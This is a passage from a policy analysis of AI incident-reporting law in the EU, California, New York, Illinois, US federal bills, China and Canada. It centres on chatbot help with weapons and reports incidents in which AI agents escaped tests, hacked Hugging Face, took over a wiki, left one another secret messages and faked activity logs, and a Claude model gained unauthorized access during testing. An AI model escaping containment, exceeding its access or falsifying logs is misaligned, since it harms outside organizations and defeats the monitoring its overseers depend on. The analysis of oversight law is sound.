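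The difference is greater for stolen weights. The Code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident with its own reporting deadline, but the Act's definition in Article 3(49) doesn't list such breaches. A non-signatory could argue that stealing a model causes none of the harms in the definition until the thieves use it. That argument might fail, because the theft of a model that was very expensive to train could count as serious harm to property.

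### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce it. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, examine models, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Companies can also be fined for giving incomplete answers to the office's questions, which matters because in a weapons case the company may hold the only copy of the user's conversation with the model.

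*The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reported that the AI Office had planned to rely mainly on informal compliance talks and to use its formal powers where talks were not enough. The office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. It has also opened a whistleblower channel, which employees can use if they think management is hiding a serious incident.

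The incidents that the office is known to have pursued concern AI agents that got out of tests and interfered with other organizations' computers. None involves a CBRN weapon, but they are the best available evidence of how companies interpret the duty to report.

OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but experts disagree about whether it had to. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably fell outside the reporting duty, because the test was internal and the model was unreleased. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about this incident in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warn that future ones may not be reportable.

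Two facts weaken the case for an exemption. The agents ran partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which Arnold and Llerena distinguish from the unreleased model also involved. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how this applies when a model escapes a supposedly closed test. In addition, OpenAI signed a Code whose reporting commitment covers a model's entire lifecycle. Küsters is still right that the Commission should clarify the rule, because developers run their most demanding tests, including those for weapons knowledge, before release.

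The record is less clear for two other incidents. OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, mostly to pass messages to one another. On September 7, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cited Reuters as reporting that the Commission had confirmed receiving OpenAI's report of the incident. The Commission would not disclose when OpenAI filed the report, so outsiders couldn't judge whether there had been undue delay.

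Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident at all. Both versions seem to be based on the same remarks by a Commission spokesperson, who warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box." Reports to the AI Office aren't public, and here even specialist reporters disagreed about whether one existed.

Euractiv also confirmed with the Commission that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used it for harmless tasks and that the company couldn't confirm any such attempt. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious incident" fairly narrowly. If so, OpenAI is unlikely to volunteer a report about a user who asked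 for a poison recipe but, as far as anyone knows, never made the poison.

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the first test of the rules. The AI Office had found the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Anthropic case concerned a Claude model that gained unauthorized access to three organizations during testing. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission's questions cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what each company has since changed.

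The Commission is preparing formal investigations and could open them in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission is still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has not announced a fine under Article 55.

### The five test cases under EU law

**The attack** is the easiest case. Three people are dead, so a signatory has ten days to report it after learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model helped the killer. The definition has no geographical limit, so an attack in Canada could arguably count too. Whether the AI Office would then have to warn Canada is a separate question. The report would explain what the model contributed. It would not help the victims, and it would help the police only if the company or the AI Office passed it to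 them.

A company that has signed the Code must report **the stolen weights** within five days. A company that hasn't signed could dispute that it has to report them, and any company could try to invoke the research exemption if the model was unreleased.

**The alarming test** is not a serious incident, because a test result hasn't harmed anyone. The Code partly fills the gap by requiring signatories to describe their risk assessment in the Model Report, a kind of capability report that the AI Office should have by the time the model goes on the market. The report may come too late for officials to influence the release decision, and there may be no Model Report at all if the developer shelves the model or keeps it for internal use.

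In the case of **the late discovery**, the company doesn't have to file an incident report while it knows of no harm. The model's usable answer looks like a near miss, so a signatory might have to reconsider its safeguards and eventually update the Model Report. The hundreds of ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons seem to fit this case, at least where they got accurate answers. If a poisoning came to light a year later, the reporting deadline would start to run only when the company connected the poisoning to its model.

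**The refused user** falls outside Article 55. The refusal worked, so this is hardly even a near miss, and a company could ban a hundred such users without having to report any of them under the Act. (Article 18 of the Digital Services Act separately requires hosting services to report certain suspected crimes.) If one of those users then got weapon instructions from a rival's chatbot and killed someone, the rival would have to report the death. The company that refused would not, because its model had no part in the killing, even if its logs held the earliest evidence of the plan.

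## What must be reported under the California, New York and Illinois laws?

The three American state laws set a much higher threshold for reporting than the EU's Code. A single death is enough under the Code, but in California a company whose model helped a poisoner probably does not have to report the incident unless the poisoner killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word, so their laws have the same gap, although their reporting deadlines are shorter.

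### Who has to report, and from when

Only California's law is in effect so far. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, while New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Governor Hochul of New York signed RAISE in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it, and signed the amendments in March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it is the first state AI law to require independent audits, which begin in 2028.

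All three laws use California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. They also define a category of "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to the large ones. A start-up with little revenue that trained a model above the threshold would therefore have to report incidents but would face no civil penalty for failing to do so.

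New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, a condition any major chatbot meets. None of the three definitions restricts where the harm must occur, so a large enough attack abroad could count.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

What developers must report is a "critical safety incident." AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
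2. Harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and it must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three items require actual harm. The fourth does not, but it covers what a model does to its developer, so it doesn't apply to a user asking about nerve agents. Unless the user is running stolen weights, weapons misuse is reportable only under the second item, so whether it must be reported depends heavily on the definition of "catastrophic risk".

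A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The event must also involve the model giving "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

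The laws make an exception for information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. If a model repeated a method from an old chemistry textbook, the developer could argue that there was no catastrophic risk, no matter how many people died. The exception is a reasonable way to avoid blaming AI for information already in libraries, but it works badly as part of a reporting trigger because the developer has to research what is already public before it knows whether it must report. The laws also don't define "expert-level".

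### Why three deaths may not be enough

Suppose a killer uses a model's instructions to make a toxin and three people die. Nobody stole the weights, and the model didn't escape control or deceive its developer. Only the second category could apply, and it can be read in two ways.

On the stricter reading, a catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of more than 50 casualties, so it has "materialized" only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured. Arnold and Llerena appear to read the laws this way, since they treat 50 as a measure of the harm itself. An attack that killed 40 people and seriously injured ten would be one casualty short of the threshold.

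The looser reading relies on the category's wording, which refers to "harm," not to catastrophic harm. If the model gave expert help with an attack that could have killed hundreds but killed three because the wind changed, the attack would fall in the category because the danger was catastrophic and some harm resulted. This argument is reasonable, but it works only for attacks that could have been much bigger. It would not cover a man who poisons three relatives at dinner, because he never put 50 people at risk.

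The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, if only because the company is the first to decide whether an incident must be reported and has good reason to prefer that reading. Oddly, this reading would require a developer to report an AI agent that escaped its control and broke one person's arm, but not a chatbot that helped someone poison 40 people.

### Deadlines, recipients and penalties

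| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines, or has facts for a reasonable belief, that one occurred | has facts for a reasonable belief that one occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | an office within the Department of Financial Services | the state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
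| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | same | same |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | same as New York |
| State's first summary of incidents | January 1, 2027 | 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois column follows the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

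New York nearly adopted California's 15-day deadline. Governor Hochul proposed giving companies 15 days and requiring a report only when an incident had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), but legislative leaders negotiated the terms back to 72 hours and a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The reasonable-belief standard may matter more than the shorter deadline. A company in California that is still investigating can say it hasn't yet discovered an incident, and the 15 days don't begin. In New York, it would have to report once the facts pointed to an incident, even if its staff still disagreed about what those facts meant.

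New York and Illinois also copied California's four-item form, which has no field for the conversation or the safeguard that failed. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but, unlike a signatory to the EU's Code, doesn't have to. An official who wanted to know how a model came to explain a toxin would have to ask the developer, which might not answer.

The fines are small for companies this large. For a developer just over the $500 million revenue threshold, California's maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, compared with the 3 percent the European Commission can impose. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine. The Illinois audits won't add much pressure to report either. As METR describes them, they check whether a developer followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports, and incident reporting is in a different section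 of the act. An auditor might find that a company had no process for spotting incidents, but wouldn't necessarily look for incidents the company spotted and didn't report.

### Does the 24-hour rule cover a planned attack?

The 24-hour rule looks like the only part of these laws that might apply to a dangerous user before anyone is hurt. It covers imminent danger, and it is the only provision on incident reports that mentions the police as a recipient. METR's summary table lists it in a separate row, "Incidents posing imminent risk of death or serious injury," which a hurried reader could take to include a user who says he will release a gas tomorrow.

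The imminent-risk rule doesn't cover someone who only has a plan. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), as under the other two acts, the rule applies when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, and a plan isn't a critical safety incident. The rule shortens the deadline for events that are already reportable and adds no new ones.

So in a weapons case it would apply only after a disaster that was still going on. If an engineered infection had made 60 people seriously ill and was spreading, a developer that found the attacker's conversations would have a day to contact the police or a public health agency. The report would be useful because the conversations might identify the organism, but doctors would already have been treating patients for some time.

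The drafting is also ambiguous. The developer must disclose to an authority that is appropriate to the incident "and as required by law." This could mean that the disclosure must follow any other rules that apply, or that the developer must disclose only where another law demands it. The first reading is better because the second would make the rule almost redundant, but a reluctant company could argue for the second.

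### The Hugging Face breach

No publicly known CBRN case has tested these definitions. The best substitute is the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. It was one of the first publicly known cyberattacks by frontier models acting on their own, and it happened when California's law had been in force for half a year.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so three of the four categories did not apply. Arnold and Llerena then examined each element of the fourth.

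Arnold and Llerena first considered whether the incident involved deception. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and looked for the test answers, which might count as deceiving their developer. Or they might simply have used every means available to finish a task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

California's law makes an exception for some tests. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment and had switched off some safeguards to do so. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text. The exception covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior," and OpenAI hadn't designed this one to produce an attack on a real company.

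The last requirement, which they considered the hardest to satisfy, is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk." Better hacking skills could make an AI agent more dangerous, but so could most improvements in AI, and a breach with no injuries is far short of 50 casualties. Because every element must be present, doubt about any one of them is enough for a company not to report.

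California's officials agreed that the breach wasn't reportable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. But an independent investigation published later that month found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is a clear case of subverting a developer's monitoring. The office had taken its position before the public learned this, and there is no sign that it reconsidered. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether this incident was reportable.

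If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, the public might never have learned of it.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the trigger is circular. A company often can't tell whether an event demonstrates increased risk without an investigation, but the report is supposed to start the investigation. The same problem would arise with weapons misuse. A developer reading an old conversation about a toxin would have to decide whether the help was expert-level, whether the information was already public and whether the model materially contributed to what followed. It would need help from toxicologists and probably the police to decide, but it wouldn't have to tell either of them anything until it had decided.

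### Should the triggers be wider?

There is a good case for narrow reporting triggers. A company that can be fined for not reporting should be able to tell when it must report, and it is easier to establish that people were killed or injured than that an event was surprising. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul made a related objection that the original RAISE bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Each state's office must also review every report that a developer files, and a disaster agency or financial regulator probably employs few people who can judge a conversation about biology.

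The laws also passed because they were narrow. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. After the veto, Wiener introduced the more modest SB 53, and New York and Illinois adopted versions of it within ten months of its signing.

Arnold and Llerena reply that a report under these laws is only a date and a few sentences, so broad reporting criteria would add little work for companies. They would keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. Under their proposal, even if nobody was harmed, companies would have to report model theft, loss of control, and events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in fields such as biology, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. If a full report would interfere with fixing the problem,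 a company could send a brief notice first. Regulators could also revise the list as everyone learns which events matter.

Their case is stronger, at least for stolen weights and failed safeguards. Clarity is a weak argument for the present definition, which depends on phrases like "materially contribute" and "deceptive techniques." "Somebody has copied the weights" is much clearer than these. Clarity is a better argument against requiring companies to report anything "unexpected," because two honest companies could disagree about what surprised them.

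Even Arnold and Llerena's list would leave out most cases in which a model refuses a user's request, because nothing unexpected happens, no new capability comes to light and the safeguard works. To cover those cases, a law would need a trigger based on the user's conduct.

Pressure to widen the California law has come from AI companies, including OpenAI, which once fought it. Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3 for the government to force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, and OpenAI called for stronger rules on August 21, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in November,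 according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

The agencies may not be able to fix the reporting trigger, however, because the statute defines a critical safety incident and changing that definition would presumably take another act. SB 53 provides for an annual review, but only of its definitions of a frontier model and the two classes of developer. New York's regulator has broader power to make rules and might use it to ask for more detailed reports.

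### What has California received so far?

California has not yet published a summary of the reports it received in 2026. The state's list of reports that agencies owe the legislature (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*) shows that the first summary is due on January 1, 2027, and that none has been filed. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated, and the reports behind it are exempt from public-records requests.

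Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Mission Local reported. The January summary may not settle that, because if it lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether nothing qualified or companies decided for themselves that nothing did. Given the definition, an empty list in the first year would be unsurprising even if every company had complied fully.

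That is awkward for SB 53, whose main purpose is to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to learn about AI's risks before writing stricter rules. The report is sympathetic to the law but lists getting enough information about serious incidents to the government among California's remaining tasks.

### The five test cases under the state laws

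None of the three laws requires a report about a user whose request was refused, because no harm has materialized. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply even if the user names the day of a planned attack.

**The late discovery** also doesn't have to be reported as long as nobody is hurt. New York's "reasonable belief" standard doesn't change this, because it lowers how sure a developer must be that an incident happened, not how serious the incident must be. Two other provisions might have some effect. A developer may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it would have to be careful about claiming that its weapons safeguards work. METR also points out that the commitments in a large developer's published safety framework are legally binding, so a company that had promised there to tell the state about failed safeguards would have to do so or risk a fine. But none of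 the three acts requires that promise, and a cautious lawyer would advise against making it.

**The alarming test** isn't an incident, but another reporting duty might cover it. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months, and New York and Illinois have the same requirement. But a model that could help novices make a biological weapon is mainly dangerous once novices can use it, so a developer could argue that the test result has nothing to do with internal use. If the developer releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments no later than the release, so officials may learn of the result only when the public does, and they may never learn of it if the developer shelves the model. Arnold and Llerena add that a company has a reason to assess less when a reporting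 duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard.

The theft of the weights becomes reportable only when someone is injured or killed, possibly months after the theft. The $1 billion threshold doesn't make it reportable sooner, because the damage must come from the model doing one of the three listed things, and being copied by a human thief isn't one of them. A publicly traded developer may have another duty. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that federal securities rules give such companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they judge it material to investors. An employee might also tell California about a theft that the company had no duty to report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for addressing these risks who tell the attorney general, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the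 company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

An attack that kills three people is probably not reportable in any of the three states. The developer could still voluntarily give the attacker's conversations with the model to the police, as it can today. If the same attack killed 60 people with expert help from a model, the developer would have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, unless people were still in imminent danger.

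## Does any law or bill cover attempts that cause no harm?

Two laws already in force can require companies to report a user who asks an AI for help with a weapon but harms no one. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report users who engage in illegal activities. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten life, although it is unclear whether a chatbot is a hosting service. Two reporting bills in the US Congress go further than the state laws on stolen weights and dangerous capabilities, but neither requires a report about a user whose request the model refused. A Canadian bill would have a regulator advise companies on when to call the police but would not require them to call.

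### The AI Incident Reporting Act

H.R. 9477, Representative Moran's bill in the U.S. House, would require a developer to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that something reportable has occurred. The Secretary could shorten this deadline, and would have to require faster reports when serious harm was imminent or under way. In those cases, the Secretary would then have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders and the chairs of several committees.

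Under the bill's weapons trigger, a developer would have to report model capabilities that could "materially enable or accelerate" the development, acquisition or use of CBRN or explosive weapons, even if nobody had asked the model for such help. The model must be able to give this help to people who would otherwise lack it, and the help must be fast, sophisticated or widespread enough to pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. The bill's trigger for deceptive models exempts some behavior that appears only in tests, but the weapons trigger has no such exemption, so developers would have to report capabilities found only in the laboratory.

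That makes it a true capability report with a deadline in days, which neither the EU nor the three states require. But it is much less useful for finding dangerous users. A capability belongs to the model, so a developer could report it once and then argue that many later conversations about the same toxin showed no new capability.

### The near-miss clause

The bill comes closest to covering attempts in its clause on near misses. The clause applies when an incident or harm was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but did not happen "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. The bill's examples of such circumstances are a third party's conduct, a user's lack of capability or intent, or "other fortuity."

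If a model gave a man a working method for making a toxin and a chemical supplier then refused to sell him an ingredient, the developer would have to report the incident, because its safeguards failed and the supplier prevented the attack. If the model had refused to answer, the safeguards would have worked and the clause wouldn't apply, however determined the man was.

This distinction makes sense for a regulator that wants to know which safeguards fail, and it spares Commerce many reports about refusals. But it selects cases by how well the model's safeguards worked, even though the man in the second version is as dangerous as the man in the first.

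The clause is also harder to apply than it looks. It treats a user's lack of intent as a kind of luck, yet an attack was hardly "reasonably likely" if the user never intended one. One way to resolve this is to judge likelihood by the model's answer rather than by the user who received it, because a model that gives a working recipe to everyone who asks will eventually give it to someone who wants to use it. On that reading, a developer would have to report a usable recipe even if the user turned out to be a curious student. A developer that preferred not to report would argue that harm was never likely, because the student had no intention of poisoning anyone.

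Companies could also use the word "only" to argue against reporting. OpenAI banned the users who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, including those who got accurate answers. It could say that the bans were a mitigation, so luck was not the only thing that prevented harm. This argument is weak, because banned users still have the information they received, but the company would be the first to decide whether the incident had to be reported.

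A developer also has to know why nothing happened, and it usually can't find out once it has banned the user. It would learn about the chemical supplier only if somebody told it.

The bill has no trigger specifically for an attack that succeeds. The near-miss clause covers harm that someone or something prevented, and the other triggers cover capabilities, model behavior and theft. A developer whose model helped a poisoner kill three people would have to report under the capabilities trigger, because the killings showed what the model could do. The gap is probably an oversight, since it is hard to see why Congress would want reports of prevented attacks but not of successful ones.

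The bill would allow reporting rules to cover users whose requests were refused, without a new act of Congress. The Secretary of Commerce could add, by regulation, any other capability, incident or "combination of circumstances" relating to serious harm to national security or public safety. That could include, for example, users who repeatedly try to get around refusals on nerve agents. The Secretary would have to justify the burden, because the bill also directs the Secretary to minimize ambiguity, duplication and undue reporting.

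The penalties are heavier than in the states. The Secretary could impose up to $2 million for a violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a report that came 30 days late could in theory cost $60 million. Any developer that the Secretary had designated could face these fines, whatever its revenue, including a company that had altered somebody else's model enough to meet the threshold. Commerce could also subpoena records, which would let it check whether a company that reported nothing had something to report. (The bill restricts the use of a report against the company that filed it.)

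### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) describes it in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

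The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' term "critical safety incident" and their four triggers, but only one of its triggers requires harm. A developer would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, any other unauthorized access to them, and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The trigger for a model that deceives its developer is the same as in the states.

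The trigger that still requires harm, the materialization of a catastrophic risk, is also the only one that would normally cover weapons misuse. It keeps the states' casualty and damage thresholds. The bill replaces the states' vague, undefined term "expert-level assistance" with assistance that "is not publicly available," but a developer would still have to find out what was already public.

The developer would have 72 hours to report to the Department of Commerce after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. As in the states, a user's plan is not an incident, so this rule wouldn't cover someone who announces an attack. But it could require a warning before an attack if the model's weights were stolen,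 because the theft would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. A developer that learned the thieves were about to use the model to kill people would have to tell the police within 24 hours.

Each violation could cost any frontier developer up to $1 million per day. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue over violations. Members of the public could also file confidential reports of critical safety incidents with Commerce, which would help an outside researcher or an employee who thought an event qualified when management didn't.

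The bill has no direct equivalent of H.R. 9477's capability trigger. It copies the states' rules requiring companies to publish risk assessments at release and summarize the risks of internal use. Companies would send the summaries to Commerce. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed independent verifier. If the verifier found that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

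So an alarming test result might reach the government through the verifier even if the developer didn't report it. The timing would depend on whether the risk counts as "imminent," which the bill defines as "present or impending." A company could argue that a model able to teach novices to make a biological weapon poses no impending risk until someone plans to release it.

Commerce could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order. On the same day, House members unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, which would also authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Using a power like this might stop a model from teaching anyone else to make a toxin, but it wouldn't show the police who has already learned how.

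### Would the federal bills replace state law?

H.R. 9477 has no clause overriding state reporting laws, so a developer might have to report the same theft to Commerce within seven days and, once someone had been hurt, to New York within 72 hours.

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting. The ban in the July bill has no end date. A draft that its sponsors circulated in June would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

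The word "new" leaves it unclear whether the California, New York and Illinois laws would survive. It could mean duties created after the federal act, which would spare existing ones, or any duty that federal law doesn't already impose. The bar on enforcing such laws, as well as adopting them, supports the second reading, as does the sponsors' stated aim of avoiding a patchwork of state rules.

A larger problem is that the bill defines incident reporting more broadly when it restricts states than when it binds developers. It would bar states from requiring reports of a "material failure of a safety mitigation" without requiring those reports itself. If a chatbot explained a nerve agent to a user and nobody was hurt, the company wouldn't have to report it to Commerce, and California couldn't pass a law requiring a report. The bill would also block the broader triggers that Arnold and Llerena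 propose for the states.

The bill might not cover refused attempts. When a model refuses a request, no safeguard has failed, and a user's conversation isn't obviously an event in the "development, training, evaluation, or release" of a model, as the bill describes the other events it covers. States would also keep the power to enforce generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. A state law requiring every company to report credible threats to life, whether they arrived by chatbot, email or telephone, would have a good chance of surviving, and a better one than a similar rule that applied only to AI developers.

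None of these three bills seems close to passing. The U.S. House of Representatives referred H.R. 9477 to its Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, with Moran as the only sponsor. In late August, Democratic member Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and to add language on containing AI models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). There is no sign that the House has passed any of the three since. Bills that haven't become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

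### China's duty to report illegal use

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model, and report to the authorities. If the provider discovers that someone is using the service for illegal activities, it must warn the user, limit the account or end the service, keep the records, and report the activity to the authorities.

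The second duty covers attempts more directly than anything in American law. It has no casualty threshold and applies whether or not the model answered, as long as the user was engaged in an illegal activity. China's criminal law punishes preparation for a crime as well as the crime itself, so a user who was gathering instructions for a poisoning could be reportable even if the model refused. A novelist asking the same questions would not be reportable, if the provider could tell that the purpose was fiction.

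The duty to keep records is also useful in a weapons case, because a provider that bans a user can't also delete the conversation.

Article 14 is vague on the points that matter most for enforcement. It sets no deadline, doesn't say how sure a provider must be before reporting, and refers only to the "relevant" authorities. Penalties come mainly from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those set no penalty, officials can issue a warning, order the provider to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service. There is little public evidence of how often providers report users or whether any report concerned a weapon, and the article doesn't require anyone to publish a count.

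The breadth of the Chinese rule is a reason for caution about copying it. "Illegal activities" in China include forms of political speech that other countries protect, so the rule can require reports about dissidents as well as poisoners. A democratic legislature could avoid much of this problem by listing the crimes that must be reported.

The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover models a company is still testing privately or downloaded copies running abroad.

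### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It covers large chatbot services as well as social media. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, chatbot operators would have to reduce the risk of harmful content, reduce harmful behavior by the chatbot, take emergency measures in a crisis, protect children and publish a "digital safety plan."

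Section 17 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) requires a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to write guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, what information it should provide and how. Operators don't have to follow the guidelines, and nothing else in the bill requires them to alert the police.

The threshold in section 17 is lower than OpenAI's. The guidelines would apply where content gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, even if the danger is not imminent. That suits slow-moving weapons cases better than OpenAI's test does. A technical question alone might still not be enough, since the content has to suggest that a person will act.

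Under section 58, a chatbot operator's plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any," that it uses to decide whether to notify the police. The words "if any" mean that an operator could lawfully have none. If the operator has notified the police, the plan must give the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances. The public version must leave out the circumstances and anything else about the notifications that could prejudice an investigation. A Canadian count that names the agencies would still be more informative than OpenAI's published figure, which is only a total. The bill doesn't require a separate figure for CBRN cases.

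No one would receive a report under the emergency measures either. If a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone, section 51 requires the chatbot to stop the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Someone carefully planning a poisoning may never state that intention. If he does, the chatbot's response will show him that it was detected, and he will presumably ignore the crisis service.

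Section 52 could matter more because it requires operators to carry out any measures that regulations prescribe for the same situations. Read on its own, it is broad enough to let the government require operators to call the police without returning to Parliament, at least where the user has said what he intends to do. Nothing in the section shows that the government plans to use it this way.

Other parts of the bill limit what such a duty could achieve. Under Section 12, operators need not search their services for harmful content, so a company would have less to report if it searched less. Social media companies must preserve for a year any content they take down that incites violence or promotes terrorism, but the bill has no matching rule for chatbots. The bill also defines a chatbot partly by whether people could use it to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, so a specialized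 biology model that answers scientists' questions might not qualify, though ChatGPT almost certainly would.

The bill is still in committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on December 5 that the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge in defending the bill and said he was open to changes, though the government has a majority and can reject any amendment.

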